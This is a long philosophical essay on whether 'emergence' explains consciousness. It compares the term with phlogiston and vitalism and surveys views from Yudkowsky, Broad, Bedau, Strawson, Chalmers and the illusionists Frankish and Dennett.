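Chang went further in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), which argues that science does better when several systems of practice survive side by side. He writes that he became a pluralist because he could not honestly convince himself that the phlogiston theory "was simply wrong". Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, disputes this reading. He argues that there was never a single phlogiston system to preserve, only a collection of ideas and practices, and that by the late 1780s chemists had very good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, including reasons to trust his experimental work. Blumenthal and Ladyman find that every main version of the theory between 1766 and 1791 either got stuck on its own problems or included something that other believers in phlogiston could not accept. They count Cavendish's version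 among the inconsistent ones, whereas Chang sees no contradictions in it.

The most telling case for the comparison with consciousness is Richard Kirwan, the Irish chemist who worked out perhaps the most detailed version of the theory in the late 1780s. He held that inflammable air is phlogiston, and that it combines with oxygen to make water at high temperatures and "fixed air", our carbon dioxide, at low ones. This let him explain the weight of calces by the water or fixed air inside them. But chemists could get fixed air out of a calx only if it contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan gave up the theory in 1791, mainly, he said, because he knew of no clear and decisive experiment in which phlogiston and oxygen formed fixed air.

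Nobody can give up a mere label for a reason like that, so phlogiston, at least as Priestley and Kirwan used it, was much closer to a falsifiable theory that its defenders kept repairing than to an empty word. It connected burning, rusting and smelting, which are in fact related, and suggested an experiment that worked. Yudkowsky's description fits some of the chemists' claims, such as that fire is hot because of phlogiston or that calces are caustic because they lack it, but it does not fit the theory as a whole.

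### "Emergence" in phlogiston's place

Yudkowsky opens *The Futility of Emergence* by naming emergence as a present-day idea with the same flaw as phlogiston and vitalism. The history of phlogiston makes the comparison even less favorable to emergence. Priestley could use phlogiston to predict what would happen to the red powder under the lens, but someone who says only that experience emerges from the brain has no corresponding experiment to propose. It is also hard to imagine what discovery would make this person abandon the claim, as Kirwan abandoned phlogiston. Both problems apply to someone who says only that her experience is an illusion.

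Defenders of emergence can also take some encouragement from this history. Phlogiston was most testable when chemists identified it with a gas they could collect in a jar. Before that, the word meant whatever makes things burn. A vague word can be the start of a good hypothesis if someone says what it refers to and accepts the result when an experiment contradicts the hypothesis. Whether anyone has done this for "emergent" is a separate question from whether the word alone explains anything.

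### Qualia in phlogiston's place

The other comparison likens the phenomenon itself to phlogiston. In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland used phlogiston as a precedent for eliminative materialism, the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about will turn out not to exist. His main targets were beliefs and desires, and he expected sensations to turn out to be states of the brain. But illusionists apply the same precedent to qualia, the felt qualities people describe experience as having. On their view these qualities do not exist, just as the substance once thought to leave burning wood does not exist.

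Critics who compare "emergence" to phlogiston need phlogiston theory to have been empty, while opponents of qualia need it to have been false, and therefore to have had enough content to be refuted. The theory as historians describe it supports the comparison with qualia better.

Rob Bensinger, who defends illusionism on LessWrong, discussed the comparison on Twitter with Eric Rogstad, who thought "illusionism" was a misleading name. As Rogstad understood illusionists, they believe that consciousness is real but has different properties from the ones people ascribe to it. He argued that nobody calls Einstein an illusionist about space. Physicists kept the word "space" and changed their beliefs about it, whereas chemists dropped phlogiston altogether. Rogstad asked whether consciousness is more like "space" or more like "phlogiston".

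He then proposed a neutral definition, on which consciousness is whatever causes us to talk about our experiences, and asked whether an illusionist would still deny that it exists. Frankish replied that illusionists deny only qualia, and that he uses "consciousness" in exactly this neutral sense. Bensinger also accepted that consciousness exists in some neutral sense, but did not want the agreement to hide how much he was denying. He thinks there are no qualia, and that this "cuts real dang deep" into what most people mean by consciousness. On this view, "consciousness" is like "space" and "qualia" is like "phlogiston".

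Bensinger puts qualia on the phlogiston side on the basis of three premises. The exact redness of red must cause changes in the brain, or the brain could not know about it. Physics leaves no room for nonphysical causes. And the hard problem shows that the redness does not reduce to anything physical. If all three are true, there is no such redness. One reader answered that physical and mental descriptions might both be correct accounts of the same event, so that a person screams because certain nerves fired and also because it hurt. Bensinger asked how anyone came to know about the mental description, or to type words about it, if what it describes has no physical effects. The reader replied that what it describes does have effects, just not physical ones.

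This is a philosophical argument, and a realist can reject any of its steps. Lavoisier was in a better position because he could weigh the vessel and had oxygen to replace phlogiston. Bensinger concedes that throwing out qualia "doesn't much help us build a positive account", although he thinks it spares philosophers some confusion. So denying qualia does not by itself explain why the wall looks yellow.

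It is also not obvious that phlogiston itself belongs on the "phlogiston" side. *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, by Boantza and Gal, describes how chemists kept insisting that it existed after abandoning nearly every role it was supposed to have. James St John, who translated the new French system of chemical names into English in 1788, accepted that phlogiston adds no weight to metals and does not leave sulphur when it burns. But he still called the matter of heat phlogiston, and thought it hardly mattered whether people said "phlogiston", "caloric" or "fire". A commenter on *Lost in innovation*, a LessWrong post that defends the old theory, cites an argument that phlogiston is best understood today as a property similar to energy. On that reading, Stahl was wrong to think it was a substance, but he was describing something real.

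A word can therefore survive a lot of revision, and when to stop using it is partly a choice. In the dispute about qualia, a realist might give up the claims that the look of yellow is simple, private and ineffable, and insist only that it exists. This position is something like St John's. The realist may be right, but has to say what "qualia" still means.

### Refuting phlogiston does not put out the fire

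One reply comes from the LessWrong commenter who listed four ways for an explanation of consciousness to fail. The commenter complained that opponents of subjective experience mostly attack other people's accounts of it, which is easy because nobody has a good one, but is like "refuting the phlogiston theory to prove that fire does not exist".

Another participant replied that the arguments against qualia are different, because they are meant to show that nothing could play the part people want qualia to play, as one might argue that there is no *élan vital*. He did not deny experience in the ordinary sense. If he and his wife go to a hockey game, they see slightly different parts of the action and get bored at different moments, so each has their own experience. But he denied that there is a further, ineffable aspect called "what it is like", which he had never heard anyone describe clearly.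 The first commenter was not persuaded, and answered that *élan vital* was a bad explanation of life, while words like "experience" and "qualia" explain nothing and only name what needs explaining.

Both sides accept that there is something to explain, as there was with fire, since the woman at the wall sees something and says "yellow". They disagree about whether the felt yellowness is part of what needs explaining, as Balog holds, or, like phlogiston, part of a false theory about it, as Frankish holds.

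The case of fire cannot settle this, because people could identify fire without Stahl's theory. Chemists who disagreed about phlogiston could look at the same flame and feel its heat. Only the woman can notice the felt quality of her experience, and she does so by introspection, which illusionists think misleads her. The retort works if introspection shows her the quality directly, without any theory. If introspection is instead a brain process that describes other processes, possibly wrongly, then "I can just see that it is there" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Either way, the retort refutes the argument that qualia don't exist because every theory of them so far has been bad.

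### Vitalism, and what was left to explain

Opponents of the hard problem often turn from chemistry to vitalism. Biologists explained growth, reproduction and metabolism one by one, and today nobody thinks that life needs a further ingredient. As neuroscientists explain more of what the brain does, the hard problem may fade in the same way.

Chalmers replied in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* that vitalists mainly doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as reproduction and adaptation. In his view, they agreed that these functions were what needed explaining, so their doubts disappeared once the mechanisms were known. Wöhler's urea fits this description, because it mattered only to people who thought chemistry could not do a certain job. With consciousness, Chalmers grants from the start that mechanisms can perform the functions, so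 explaining more functions will not remove the hard problem.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered by imagining a vitalist who has learned some molecular biology. This vitalist admits that scientists can explain reproduction, growth, self-repair and the rest, but calls these the easy problems and says that the hard one, life itself, remains unexplained. We would tell the vitalist that life is nothing more than these things, and Dennett thinks we should say the same to Chalmers about consciousness.

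Chalmers replied that life and consciousness differ in what we have to explain. We observe life only through what living things do, whereas experience seems to be given to us whatever we think it does. This is a good reply if the felt quality is a datum. Illusionists will say that the datum is only that experience *seems* to have such a quality, and that this seeming is one more function of the brain, which makes Chalmers's case much more like the vitalist's. They then have to identify the mechanism that produces the seeming, as biologists did for reproduction.

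## Emergence as an explanation

People suspected that the word "emergence" covered up ignorance well before Yudkowsky wrote about it. The computer scientist Danny Hillis (1988) thought the idea of intelligence as an emergent behaviour was popular partly because nobody could see how it worked. The idea let people believe both that everything in the brain has a physical cause and that no one would ever explain thought by taking the brain apart. For anyone afraid of a mechanical account of the mind, he wrote, this ignorance offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

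Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence*, published in August 2007, adds a way to check whether someone is using the word like this.

### Deleting the word, or replacing it with "magic"

Yudkowsky points out that if "emergent" just means arising from the interaction of simpler parts, it covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent tells us only that it isn't a quark. A physicist who says that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime can go on to state the equations of general relativity, which other people can check. Yudkowsky objects only to stopping before the equations. He thinks explaining intelligence by "emergence" tells us about as much as explaining gravity by the made-up term "arisence".

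He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes, so that "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". He also suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical". Each time, he asks whether a listener would know any less about how the phenomenon behaves. The network scientist Petter Holme (2023), in *A better way of thinking about emergence*, makes up a gushing passage about emergence as the wonder of life itself, then asks readers to replace "emergence" with "causality". The passage becomes silly, because anything profound about life lies in the particular mechanisms and not in causality as such.

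"Consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" does slightly better than Yudkowsky's examples, because most of its content survives when "emergent" is removed. Anyone who accepts that consciousness is a property of the brain already rejects the idea that a separate soul has the experiences. But consciousness would still be a property of the brain if every neuron had a dim consciousness of its own, just as weight is a property of a wall and also of each brick. People who add "emergent" usually mean to deny that each neuron is conscious. Some also mean that no single organ inside the brain does the experiencing, as a biologist who calls a bee colony's behaviour emergent means that the queen does not direct it.

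"Magical" isn't quite a synonym for "emergent" either. Someone who calls consciousness emergent normally expects it to change if the neurons do something else, while someone who calls it magical need not.

The sentence still leaves almost every other question unanswered. We can't use it to work out whether a sleeping brain, an octopus or a detailed computer simulation is conscious, or why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to experience. It also gives the woman at the white wall no reason to expect to see yellow.

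The claim that consciousness emerges from neurons is also easily read as a much bolder one. *The reality of emergence*, a LessWrong post, describes a "motte and bailey", in which people argue for a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that at least one of all possible systems with a hundred billion neurons is conscious, which every human brain confirms. The bold claim is that most of them are, so anyone who simulates enough randomly connected neurons will eventually get consciousness. That is a prediction, and the cerebellum already counts against it, but defenders can always say that a failed simulation was too small or too slow.

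### Does anyone use it as an explanation?

Many of the essay's first readers thought Yudkowsky's criticism was misdirected. One called superconductivity (the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures) and ferromagnetism (the kind of magnetism found in iron) perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed that they were emergent, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were too. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a lump of material that does not superconduct consists of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole. On this view, the word "emergent" does make a distinction, since it applies to superconductivity but not to its absence.

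The reader was right about the word. Someone later suggested that Yudkowsky had meant ordinary conductivity, which also depends on many parts acting together, but if so, his reply would not show that the word applies to everything. But a word can classify cases correctly without explaining them. Knowing that superconductivity is emergent doesn't help predict which metals will superconduct, or at what temperature.

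The same reader added that hardly anyone outside philosophy uses emergence as an explanation, and that Yudkowsky was attacking an imaginary opponent. Others said that scientists use the word to mark out a subject worth studying, or to contrast two kinds of explanation. One analyst might explain a market crash by listing special conditions, such as rising interest rates and investors with too much debt. Another might write down simple rules for how investors behave and show that they produce booms and crashes without any special rule for crashes. Calling the crash emergent fairly describes the second analyst's explanation, but the rules are what explain the crash.

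It is hard to say how often people use "emergence" as if it were an explanation. Yudkowsky's essay names nobody who does. In *SEQ RERUN The Futility of Emergence*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader recalled someone suggesting that our experience of free will might be an "emergent property". The reader called this "correct, but unhelpful", because everything in the brain results from neurons firing. The same reader had found a textbook on the neuroscience of economic decisions that says some psychological phenomena may resist reduction because they are emergent. In 2025 another reader searched for "the power of emergence" and found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, calls emergence "magical". Critics replied that Johnson was speaking figuratively and that searching for such a phrase is bound to turn up bad examples. Both replies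 are fair, so the evidence shows that some people use the word as an answer, but not that scientists usually do.

### Two defences of the word

About ten years after Yudkowsky's essay, the LessWrong user DragonGod argued in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that claims of emergence are predictive and can be false. DragonGod defined a system's property as emergent if it comes from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. Someone who says that human consciousness is emergent therefore predicts that single neurons are not conscious at all. The consciousness of a hive mind made up of conscious members would not be emergent by this definition, so the term distinguishes the two cases.

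DragonGod compares "emergent" with "recursive". A recursive algorithm applies itself to smaller versions of its problem. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it in two and then sorting each part the same way. Someone who knows only that quicksort is recursive can't write the algorithm, but can rule out every algorithm that isn't recursive. Deleting "recursive" from the description loses this information, and DragonGod thinks that deleting "emergent" loses information too.

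The comparison is good, but the prediction about neurons is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read the code to see whether an algorithm calls itself, but nobody knows how to examine a neuron to see whether it has a faint experience, and a neuron can't report one. So the claim rules something out, but no available observation could show that it's wrong.

Another user, gjm, accepted that the definition has some use but thought it included too much. On this definition, a brain's having a mass greater than a kilogram is an emergent property, since no neuron weighs that much, yet nobody finds it mysterious. Definitions that try to exclude such cases by requiring "radical novelty" are as vague as the word they define. Calling consciousness emergent in the original sense means only that the brain is conscious and its neurons are not, which gjm called "not exactly news".

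Calling consciousness emergent in DragonGod's sense does, however, contradict panpsychists, who hold that the basic constituents of matter already have some kind of experience. The word is therefore informative in an argument with them, but it gives no new information to two people who already agree that neurons have no experiences and want to know why the wall looks yellow.

Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who defends the word has a different useful meaning for it. The programmer Eric Raymond, for instance, said that calling intelligence emergent means that no account of it could use only neurons and groups of neurons as its explanatory units. DragonGod thought the two definitions were the same, but they seem different. A property that no single neuron has may still have a complete explanation in terms of neurons and their connections, and Raymond's definition seems to rule this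 out.

*Emergence Spirals* (2025), a blog post also published on LessWrong, tries to narrow the meaning of emergence. It accepts that most of what comes out of a system is not emergent. Traffic produces heat and noise, but these only add disorder. The post calls a system emergent when constant friction pushes it into a new stable state, which then becomes the basis for something else. Constant congestion, for example, makes road networks more efficient, and efficient roads make mass food distribution possible. Slime moulds searching for food grow networks of tubes that closely resemble the Tokyo rail system. The post takes this resemblance as a sign that both belong to a real class, which we can understand at the large scale without tracing every part.

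The reader who had searched for "the power of emergence" objected that inventing a better concept under the same name doesn't answer the criticism of the old one. The author replied that people should use criticism to refine an idea before they throw it out. Both can be right. Perhaps "emergent" should mean what the author proposes, but someone who offers the word as an answer today doesn't mean that. The author also concedes the main point, that calling something emergent does not explain what it is and only fits it to a recognisable pattern. Nobody has shown that the woman's experience of yellow fits this pattern, and even if it did, an experience of green would fit it too.

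### Weak emergence as a promise

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing weak and strong emergence, which fail as explanations for different reasons. The philosopher Mark Bedau defines the weak kind precisely in *Weak Emergence* (1997). His definition applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule that determines how the parts' states change over time. A large-scale state, made up entirely of states of the parts, is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rule and the system's outside conditions, including its starting point, "but only by simulation". This means that every derivation works through the system's history step by step.

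Bedau's main example is the Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and sending gliders across the grid. Nobody knows a shortcut for working out from the rule whether it grows for ever, so people had to run the pattern to find out. It stops growing after 1,103 steps.

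Weak emergence is respectable and not mysterious. On Bedau's definition it is also objective, because even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the R pentomino to find out how it develops. Chalmers's looser definition, on which weakly emergent facts are unexpected ones, is more open to the suspicion that "emergent" only means "surprising to me". In a 1990 note he attached to *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers calls emergence a psychological property, because it depends partly on how interesting an observer finds the result and how hard it is for that observer to work out.

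Bedau stresses that a state is weakly emergent if the derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found it or even suspects that it does. This limits the use of weak emergence as an explanation, because "consciousness is weakly emergent" could be true today and still give nobody any idea what to expect. Someone who says it is claiming that a derivation exists. That may be right, considering how many other features of living things have turned out to follow from physics and chemistry. But the woman needs the derivation itself to give yellow a higher probability than green, and until someone supplies it, her five probabilities stay as they were.

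To keep the promise, we would need what we have in the Game of Life: a rule, a starting pattern and a definition of what we are looking for. A glider is just an arrangement of five living cells that repeats itself one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so anyone watching the simulation can see when one appears. If scientists could simulate every neuron in the woman's brain, they could derive that she would turn to the wall and say "yellow". But no one can say which arrangement of neurons is the look of yellow in the way that an arrangement of cells is a glider, so the scientists would not know what to look for in the results.

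Bedau's definition of weak emergence applies only to states made up entirely of states of the parts. Anyone who says that the look of yellow is weakly emergent has therefore already assumed that it is made up this way, which Chalmers denies. The promise of explanation by weak emergence is much more secure for reports of experiences than for the experiences themselves.

Another limitation Bedau mentions is that a derivation by simulation can be so long and so full of accidental detail that nobody can follow why it comes out as it does. A successful simulation of the brain might then predict what people say about their experiences without making anyone feel that they understood those experiences. A fake explanation, by contrast, makes people feel that they understand something but predicts nothing.

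### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

C. D. Broad gave the classic example of strong emergence in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), which contrasts a clock with a chemical compound. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict exactly how one will behave from a description of its construction and the general laws of springs and moving bodies. Chemists of Broad's day had to study samples of silver chloride to learn its properties, because they could not deduce them from any amount of knowledge about silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Broad allowed that this might be only a gap in their knowledge, because if every atom consists of charged particles that all obey the same laws, someone could in theory deduce all of chemistry.

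The mathematics might be too hard for any human, so Broad replaces the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Broad then takes some facts from a chemistry book. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them. The compound, ammonia, has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen. It is a gas that dissolves readily in water and has a pungent, distinctive smell.

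If chemistry is mechanical in this way, the archangel can deduce everything on this list except the smell. The archangel would know the structure of an ammonia molecule and could work out that ammonia would cause certain changes in the lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. But Broad says the archangel could not know that these changes come with any smell, or with that smell in particular, without being told or having smelled it. He concludes that the laws connecting particles with smells and colours must be emergent, whatever turns out to be true of silver chloride.

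Broad was right to treat chemical behaviour and smell separately. Within a few years physicists had begun to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone now thinks that silver chloride is emergent in his sense. This should make us cautious about calling something impossible to deduce because nobody can yet deduce it. Broad treats smell differently because chemical behaviour consists of changes in position, shape and arrangement, which the archangel's premises already describe, whereas a smell is not a change of this kind. His argument about smell therefore depends on there being a smell in addition to everything that happens in the nose and brain, which realists accept and illusionists do not.

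Broad uses his archangel and Chalmers his colour-blind scientist to make the same point. Closer To Truth, a website about science and philosophy, quotes a later version of Chalmers's definition of strong emergence, which adds that the phenomenon "arises from" the lower level. Without this addition, anything with no connection to physics would count as emerging from it. But "arises from" is the phrase that Yudkowsky wants people to follow with a model. Chalmers's model would have to be his psychophysical laws, and in *Varieties of Emergence* he argues that such laws exist but doesn't propose any.

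### Strawson against brute emergence

The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that this kind of emergence makes no sense. His *Realistic Monism* (2006) begins with liquidity, the example most often used to make emergence seem harmless. A single water molecule isn't liquid, but many together are, because they don't bind into a rigid lattice and so can slide past one another. Liquidity is nothing more than this, and the explanation uses the same notions of shape, mass, charge and motion throughout. Strawson argues that if matter is in itself wholly without experience, no such explanation can lead from shape, mass and charge to the look of yellow.

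Strawson argues that if one thing really emerges from another, it must do so because of something about that other thing. He allows that we may be unable to understand the connection, but holds that God at least could. He calls emergence without such a connection "brute", and says that it would be a miracle every time it occurred. If brute emergence were possible, he adds, we could not exclude souls emerging from matter, or perhaps even a negative number emerging from the sum of positive ones, because "[b]rutality rules out nothing".

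He answers the comparison with vitalism much as Chalmers does, saying that life apart from experience does reduce to physics and chemistry. If a machine assembled a copy of a child atom by atom, biologists could explain in great detail how the copy grows and digests, but they could not explain its experience in the same terms. He concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of matter must already involve experience.

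Defenders of strong emergence can accept part of this. Symons (2018) argues in *Brute Facts about Emergence* that anyone who believes in emergent properties must accept some of their features as brute facts, and so must give up the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which says that everything has an explanation. Strawson is willing, at least for the sake of argument, to let the properties of fundamental particles be brute, so Chalmers can ask why basic psychophysical laws should be any less acceptable as brute facts. A miracle breaks a law of nature, but on Chalmers's view the connection between a brain state and an experience is itself a law, so it is not a miracle. Strawson replies that such a connection should not be called "emergence". He may be right, but Chalmers can stop using the word and still hold that the laws exist.

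Strawson's alternative, panpsychism, has a similar difficulty. Philip Goff argues that panpsychists rely on brute emergence too, because they have to get a person's experience out of the experiences of tiny particles, which is arguably just as unintelligible. Panpsychists are also no better at predicting afterimages, since believing that the electrons in the woman's brain have experiences gives them no reason to expect her afterimage to be yellow.

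### What a brute law would predict

A particular brute law does exclude things, so Strawson and Yudkowsky's complaint that emergence excludes nothing is true only of the general idea that brute emergence happens. For example, a law that a certain state of the visual system always comes with the look of yellow excludes that state coming with green. Broad insists that a law linking two levels is "as good a law as any other", because once people have discovered it, they can use it to design experiments, make predictions and control things. The only difference is that they must wait for an actual case before they can discover it.

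So a brute law between brain and experience, like Newton's law of gravitation, could pass Yudkowsky's test without a mechanism. What it predicts depends on the kind of law. Suppose researchers have a long list of brute laws, each pairing one brain state with what people in that state report seeing. If the list pairs the woman's state after the purple-blue patch with yellow, they can expect yellow as confidently as someone who knows how the eye adapts, and her report favours the list over the bare label as strongly as it favours the adaptation explanation. Now suppose she stares at a pattern nobody has tried, and her resulting brain state isn't on the list. The researchers have to go back to 0.2 for each of the five outcomes, and the likelihood ratio between the list and the label is 1 whatever she sees. An experience that nobody has had before wouldn't be among the five outcomes.

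Broad saw this limit and thought it unavoidable. We can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed. But he thought no one could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it, however much they knew about other colours. So even if we know that colours always accompany vibrations of a certain kind, we cannot predict that sky-blue will accompany a vibration of a particular period.

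Broad's claim seems too strong. David Hume suggested in the eighteenth century that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. If so, a law that places colours in an order could predict a shade nobody has yet seen, and this is how models of colour vision can do more than list known shades. Broad's point holds better for an experience unlike any before it, such as the first smell for a creature that had only seen and heard.

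Newton's formula was more than a list, since astronomers could use it to calculate the force between two bodies that nobody had measured before from their masses and distance. Strong emergence would be a powerful explanation if someone found a similar formula for working out the experience from a description of any brain state. Until then, strong emergentists are also making a promise, but of laws instead of a derivation.

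Strong emergence also faces a problem with reports of experience. Chalmers notes that an emergent quality may or may not affect the lower level. If it has no effect, the physical events in the woman's brain are enough to make her say "yellow", and the felt yellowness plays no part. Strong emergence then cannot explain why people report the experiences they do. If the quality does have an effect, a physicist who calculated the behaviour of her neurons from the laws of physics alone would sometimes get the wrong answer. This is a definite prediction, but the evidence for it is thin. Chalmers doesn't know whether such effects exist, and thinks they are most likely to be found in quantum measurement. Bedau calls emergence with irreducible effects of this kind "uncomfortably like magic". He complains that its defenders keep citing the same old papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which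 he does not see as the start of a thriving research programme.

### "An emergent functional property"

A LessWrong post from April 2025, now called *Why Does It Feel Like Something?*, is a good test because it describes subjective experience as "an emergent functional property" of the brain's models of itself and then names a mechanism. Brains constantly predict what their senses will deliver and correct their errors. To do this well, they need a model of the organism as well as of the world. According to the post, a person's point of view is this self-model at work, and each felt quality is the "functional signature" of one kind of information entering it.

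On this account, pain occurs when the system registers an urgent prediction error that signals damage to the body. Pain captures the person's attention and makes them avoid the cause in future. Air hunger, the desperate need to breathe, signals that carbon dioxide is rising and that the person must act immediately. The redness of red combines information about wavelength with recognition of the object and predictions about what one can do with it.

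Linking consciousness to flexible behaviour is a much better explanation than just calling it emergent. It can explain why people feel pain and hunger but not their liver removing toxins or their immune system fighting an infection. Deliberate action can help with hunger, but consciously adjusting the liver would be useless or harmful. The account therefore implies that a bodily process will become conscious when flexible behaviour can do something about it, and researchers could look for exceptions.

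The commenters were mostly unconvinced, and several said that the post did not explain why there is any experience at all. The author compared this to asking why heat feels hot, and answered that the feeling is just how the brain models signals from its temperature receptors. One critic replied that we know why a thermometer's reading goes up, but not why the same heat feels like something to a person and presumably nothing to a thermometer. The critic thought the author had only redefined "feel". The author answered that the thermometer lacks a self-model, and that the post proposes the feeling is identical to the signal's role in the self-model. Another commenter doubted this because infants probably have felt experiences before they have a self-model.

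Another objection in the thread was that nothing in the account gives a predictable pattern to how particular qualities match particular functions, so it offers "no way of predicting novel ones". The critic asked why, in that case, the account should be called mechanical. The critic wanted a principled procedure for deriving a felt quality from a brain state, not a table of known correlations. Broad's brute laws, discovered one case at a time, would amount to such a table.

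The author accepted most of this, and replied that nobody has yet worked out which feeling goes with which function and that the claim that they are identical is a hypothesis. "Mechanical" refers to the underlying process of prediction.

The critic's objection is stronger for some experiences than for others. Part of what pain is like does seem to follow from its function, since it would be strange if a signal that exists to make us stop doing something were pleasant or easy to ignore. So the account gives some reason to expect that a new kind of damage signal would feel bad. But it gives hardly any reason to expect the wall to look yellow after a minute of staring at purple-blue, because the colours have similar jobs in the self-model and nothing in the idea of a self-model determines which one we should see. The post mentions wavelength, and someone who added the details of how the eye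 adapts could predict yellow. But the prediction would come from those details, and it wouldn't require believing that experience is an emergent functional property.

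## Illusionism and the experiences people report

Someone who identifies the look of yellow with a role in the brain's self-model still has to explain why that role feels yellow. Illusionists think that no state of the woman at the white wall has the felt yellowness she seems to find, so there is no such feeling to explain. They still have to explain why she seems to find it. Critics reply that this denies the one thing she can be sure of and still leaves the yellow unexplained.

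### The case for looking for a trick

Frankish uses his comparison with psychokinesis to sort the alternatives to illusionism. Radical realists would revise science to make room for phenomenal properties. Dualists, who think experience is not physical, belong to this group. Conservative realists accept that the properties exist but expect ordinary cognitive science to explain them.

Frankish thinks that radical realists have trouble explaining why feelings matter so much to us. We avoid things that hurt and seek things that feel good. But if physical events have only physical causes, a non-physical pain cannot make anyone pull a hand out of a fire. Conservative realists avoid this problem because they think pain is a physical state with physical effects. Most of them also agree that it is not really private, ineffable or intrinsic, and Frankish asks what is left of the felt quality after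 that. He argues that they end up explaining why people would *judge* that their experiences have felt qualities, and so account only for a quasi-phenomenal property, not a felt one.

Illusionists think this is all there is to explain. Frankish illustrates the idea with an example from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that cannot exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory designed an ungainly object that looks just like it from one angle. Explaining what people see from that angle requires explaining only the object and the angle, not how an impossible triangle came to exist. Humphrey suggests that some brain states are similar. They are unremarkable to a scientist who examines them from outside but seem magical to the person who introspects them.

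The illusion problem that replaces the hard problem is therefore a question about mechanisms. Chalmers counts the closely related meta-problem among his easy problems, because reports are behaviour. But the introspective states that produce the illusion must not have felt qualities of their own, or the hard problem would return for illusionists.

### "You are denying the data"

The most basic objection is that phenomenal properties are among the things a theory of consciousness has to explain, rather than inventions meant to explain something else, so a theory that denies them fails from the start. In *The Illusion of Illusionism*, Tallis invites anyone who doubts this to try doubting a toothache.

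Frankish replies that the data are people's reports, and that scientists can explain a report without believing it. He cites Dennett's story of a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Anthropologists write down everything the tribe says about Feenoman and accept the tribe's word on what the god is supposed to be like, but they leave open what explains the stories. A researcher can treat the woman's account of the yellow wall in the same way.

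Realists can answer that she is directly aware of the yellowness, so her belief in it does not rest on a story. Chalmers calls this awareness *acquaintance*, and holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is acquainted with it simply by having it, with no process in between that could go wrong. Frankish objects that such certainty would be of no use to her. To remember the yellowness, think about it or mention it to her friend, she has to represent it in her mind, and representations can be mistaken. Goff pointed out that data do not have to be certain. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish agrees, but adds that uncertain data can be revised when a good theory conflicts with them, which is all that illusionists need.

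This makes it possible to hold that there are no phenomenal properties, but it does not make that view likely. Balog, in *Illusionism’s discontent*, compares it to the view that the external world is an illusion, which also fits our data in a sense but hardly anyone takes seriously. She thinks that belief in felt qualities is as basic as belief in the external world. Other realists make what Chalmers has called a "Moorean" argument, after G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than he was of any sceptic's premises. They find it more obvious that they have phenomenal experiences than that any argument for illusionism is sound. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) defends illusionism by arguing that realists cannot show that their premise has the kind of support the Moorean argument requires.

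Balog's comparison also has a weakness. Someone who doubts that a stick in water is bent can take it out, feel it or measure it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, whom Frankish cites, points out that we cannot check introspection by changing our vantage point or using an instrument. We therefore have better evidence that the stick is real than that the felt yellowness is, even if both seem equally obvious.

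A related worry is that illusionism undermines the science it relies on. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, argues that people worked out the physical picture of the world from their conscious experience, so if experience is completely unreliable, we should trust that picture less. Historians would likewise have to rethink ancient Egypt if a central book on it turned out to be worthless. Frankish replies that only the apparent felt quality is illusory. Someone can be right that there is a red postbox across the street and wrong that seeing it has a reddish feel. This seems a good reply, since surveyors and chemists need their eyes to distinguish things reliably but do not need their experiences to have felt qualities.

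### Seeming and being

The philosophers John Searle and Saul Kripke object that the distinction between appearance and reality does not apply to consciousness. A thing can look like a Penrose triangle without being one, but someone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. Searle writes that in the case of consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish answers that when illusionists say the woman "seems" to have a yellowish experience, they mean that she represents herself as having one, and people can represent things that are not there. Seeming and being would be the same if "seems" meant that she had an inner experience with the same feel. The representation need not be yellowish either. A reviewer of Dennett in Inference makes this point about an afterimage in which people seem to see the red stripes of the American flag. Whatever in the brain represents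 the stripes is neither red nor striped, just as the American eagle represents a large country without being large.

Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, objects that the illusion itself seems some way to the person who has it, which is what illusionists set out to deny. Tallis argues that a puddle's reflection of a cloud represents the cloud only when a conscious observer sees it. If every representation needs a conscious observer, so does every misrepresentation, and the illusion problem is harder to solve than the hard problem.

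The disagreement is therefore about whether anything can represent something without a conscious subject. A bank's computer can store the wrong address for a customer when nobody is looking at the screen. Tallis could say that the record is about the customer only because conscious people set up the system. Illusionists have to explain how brain states can be about anything without such help, and many other philosophers are trying to explain this too. Dennett complains that people ask "whose illusion?" and then dismiss his view as refuting itself. Frankish answers that the audience is the whole person. In his view, no spectator inside the head watches the illusion, and many unconscious systems share the work of reacting to it.

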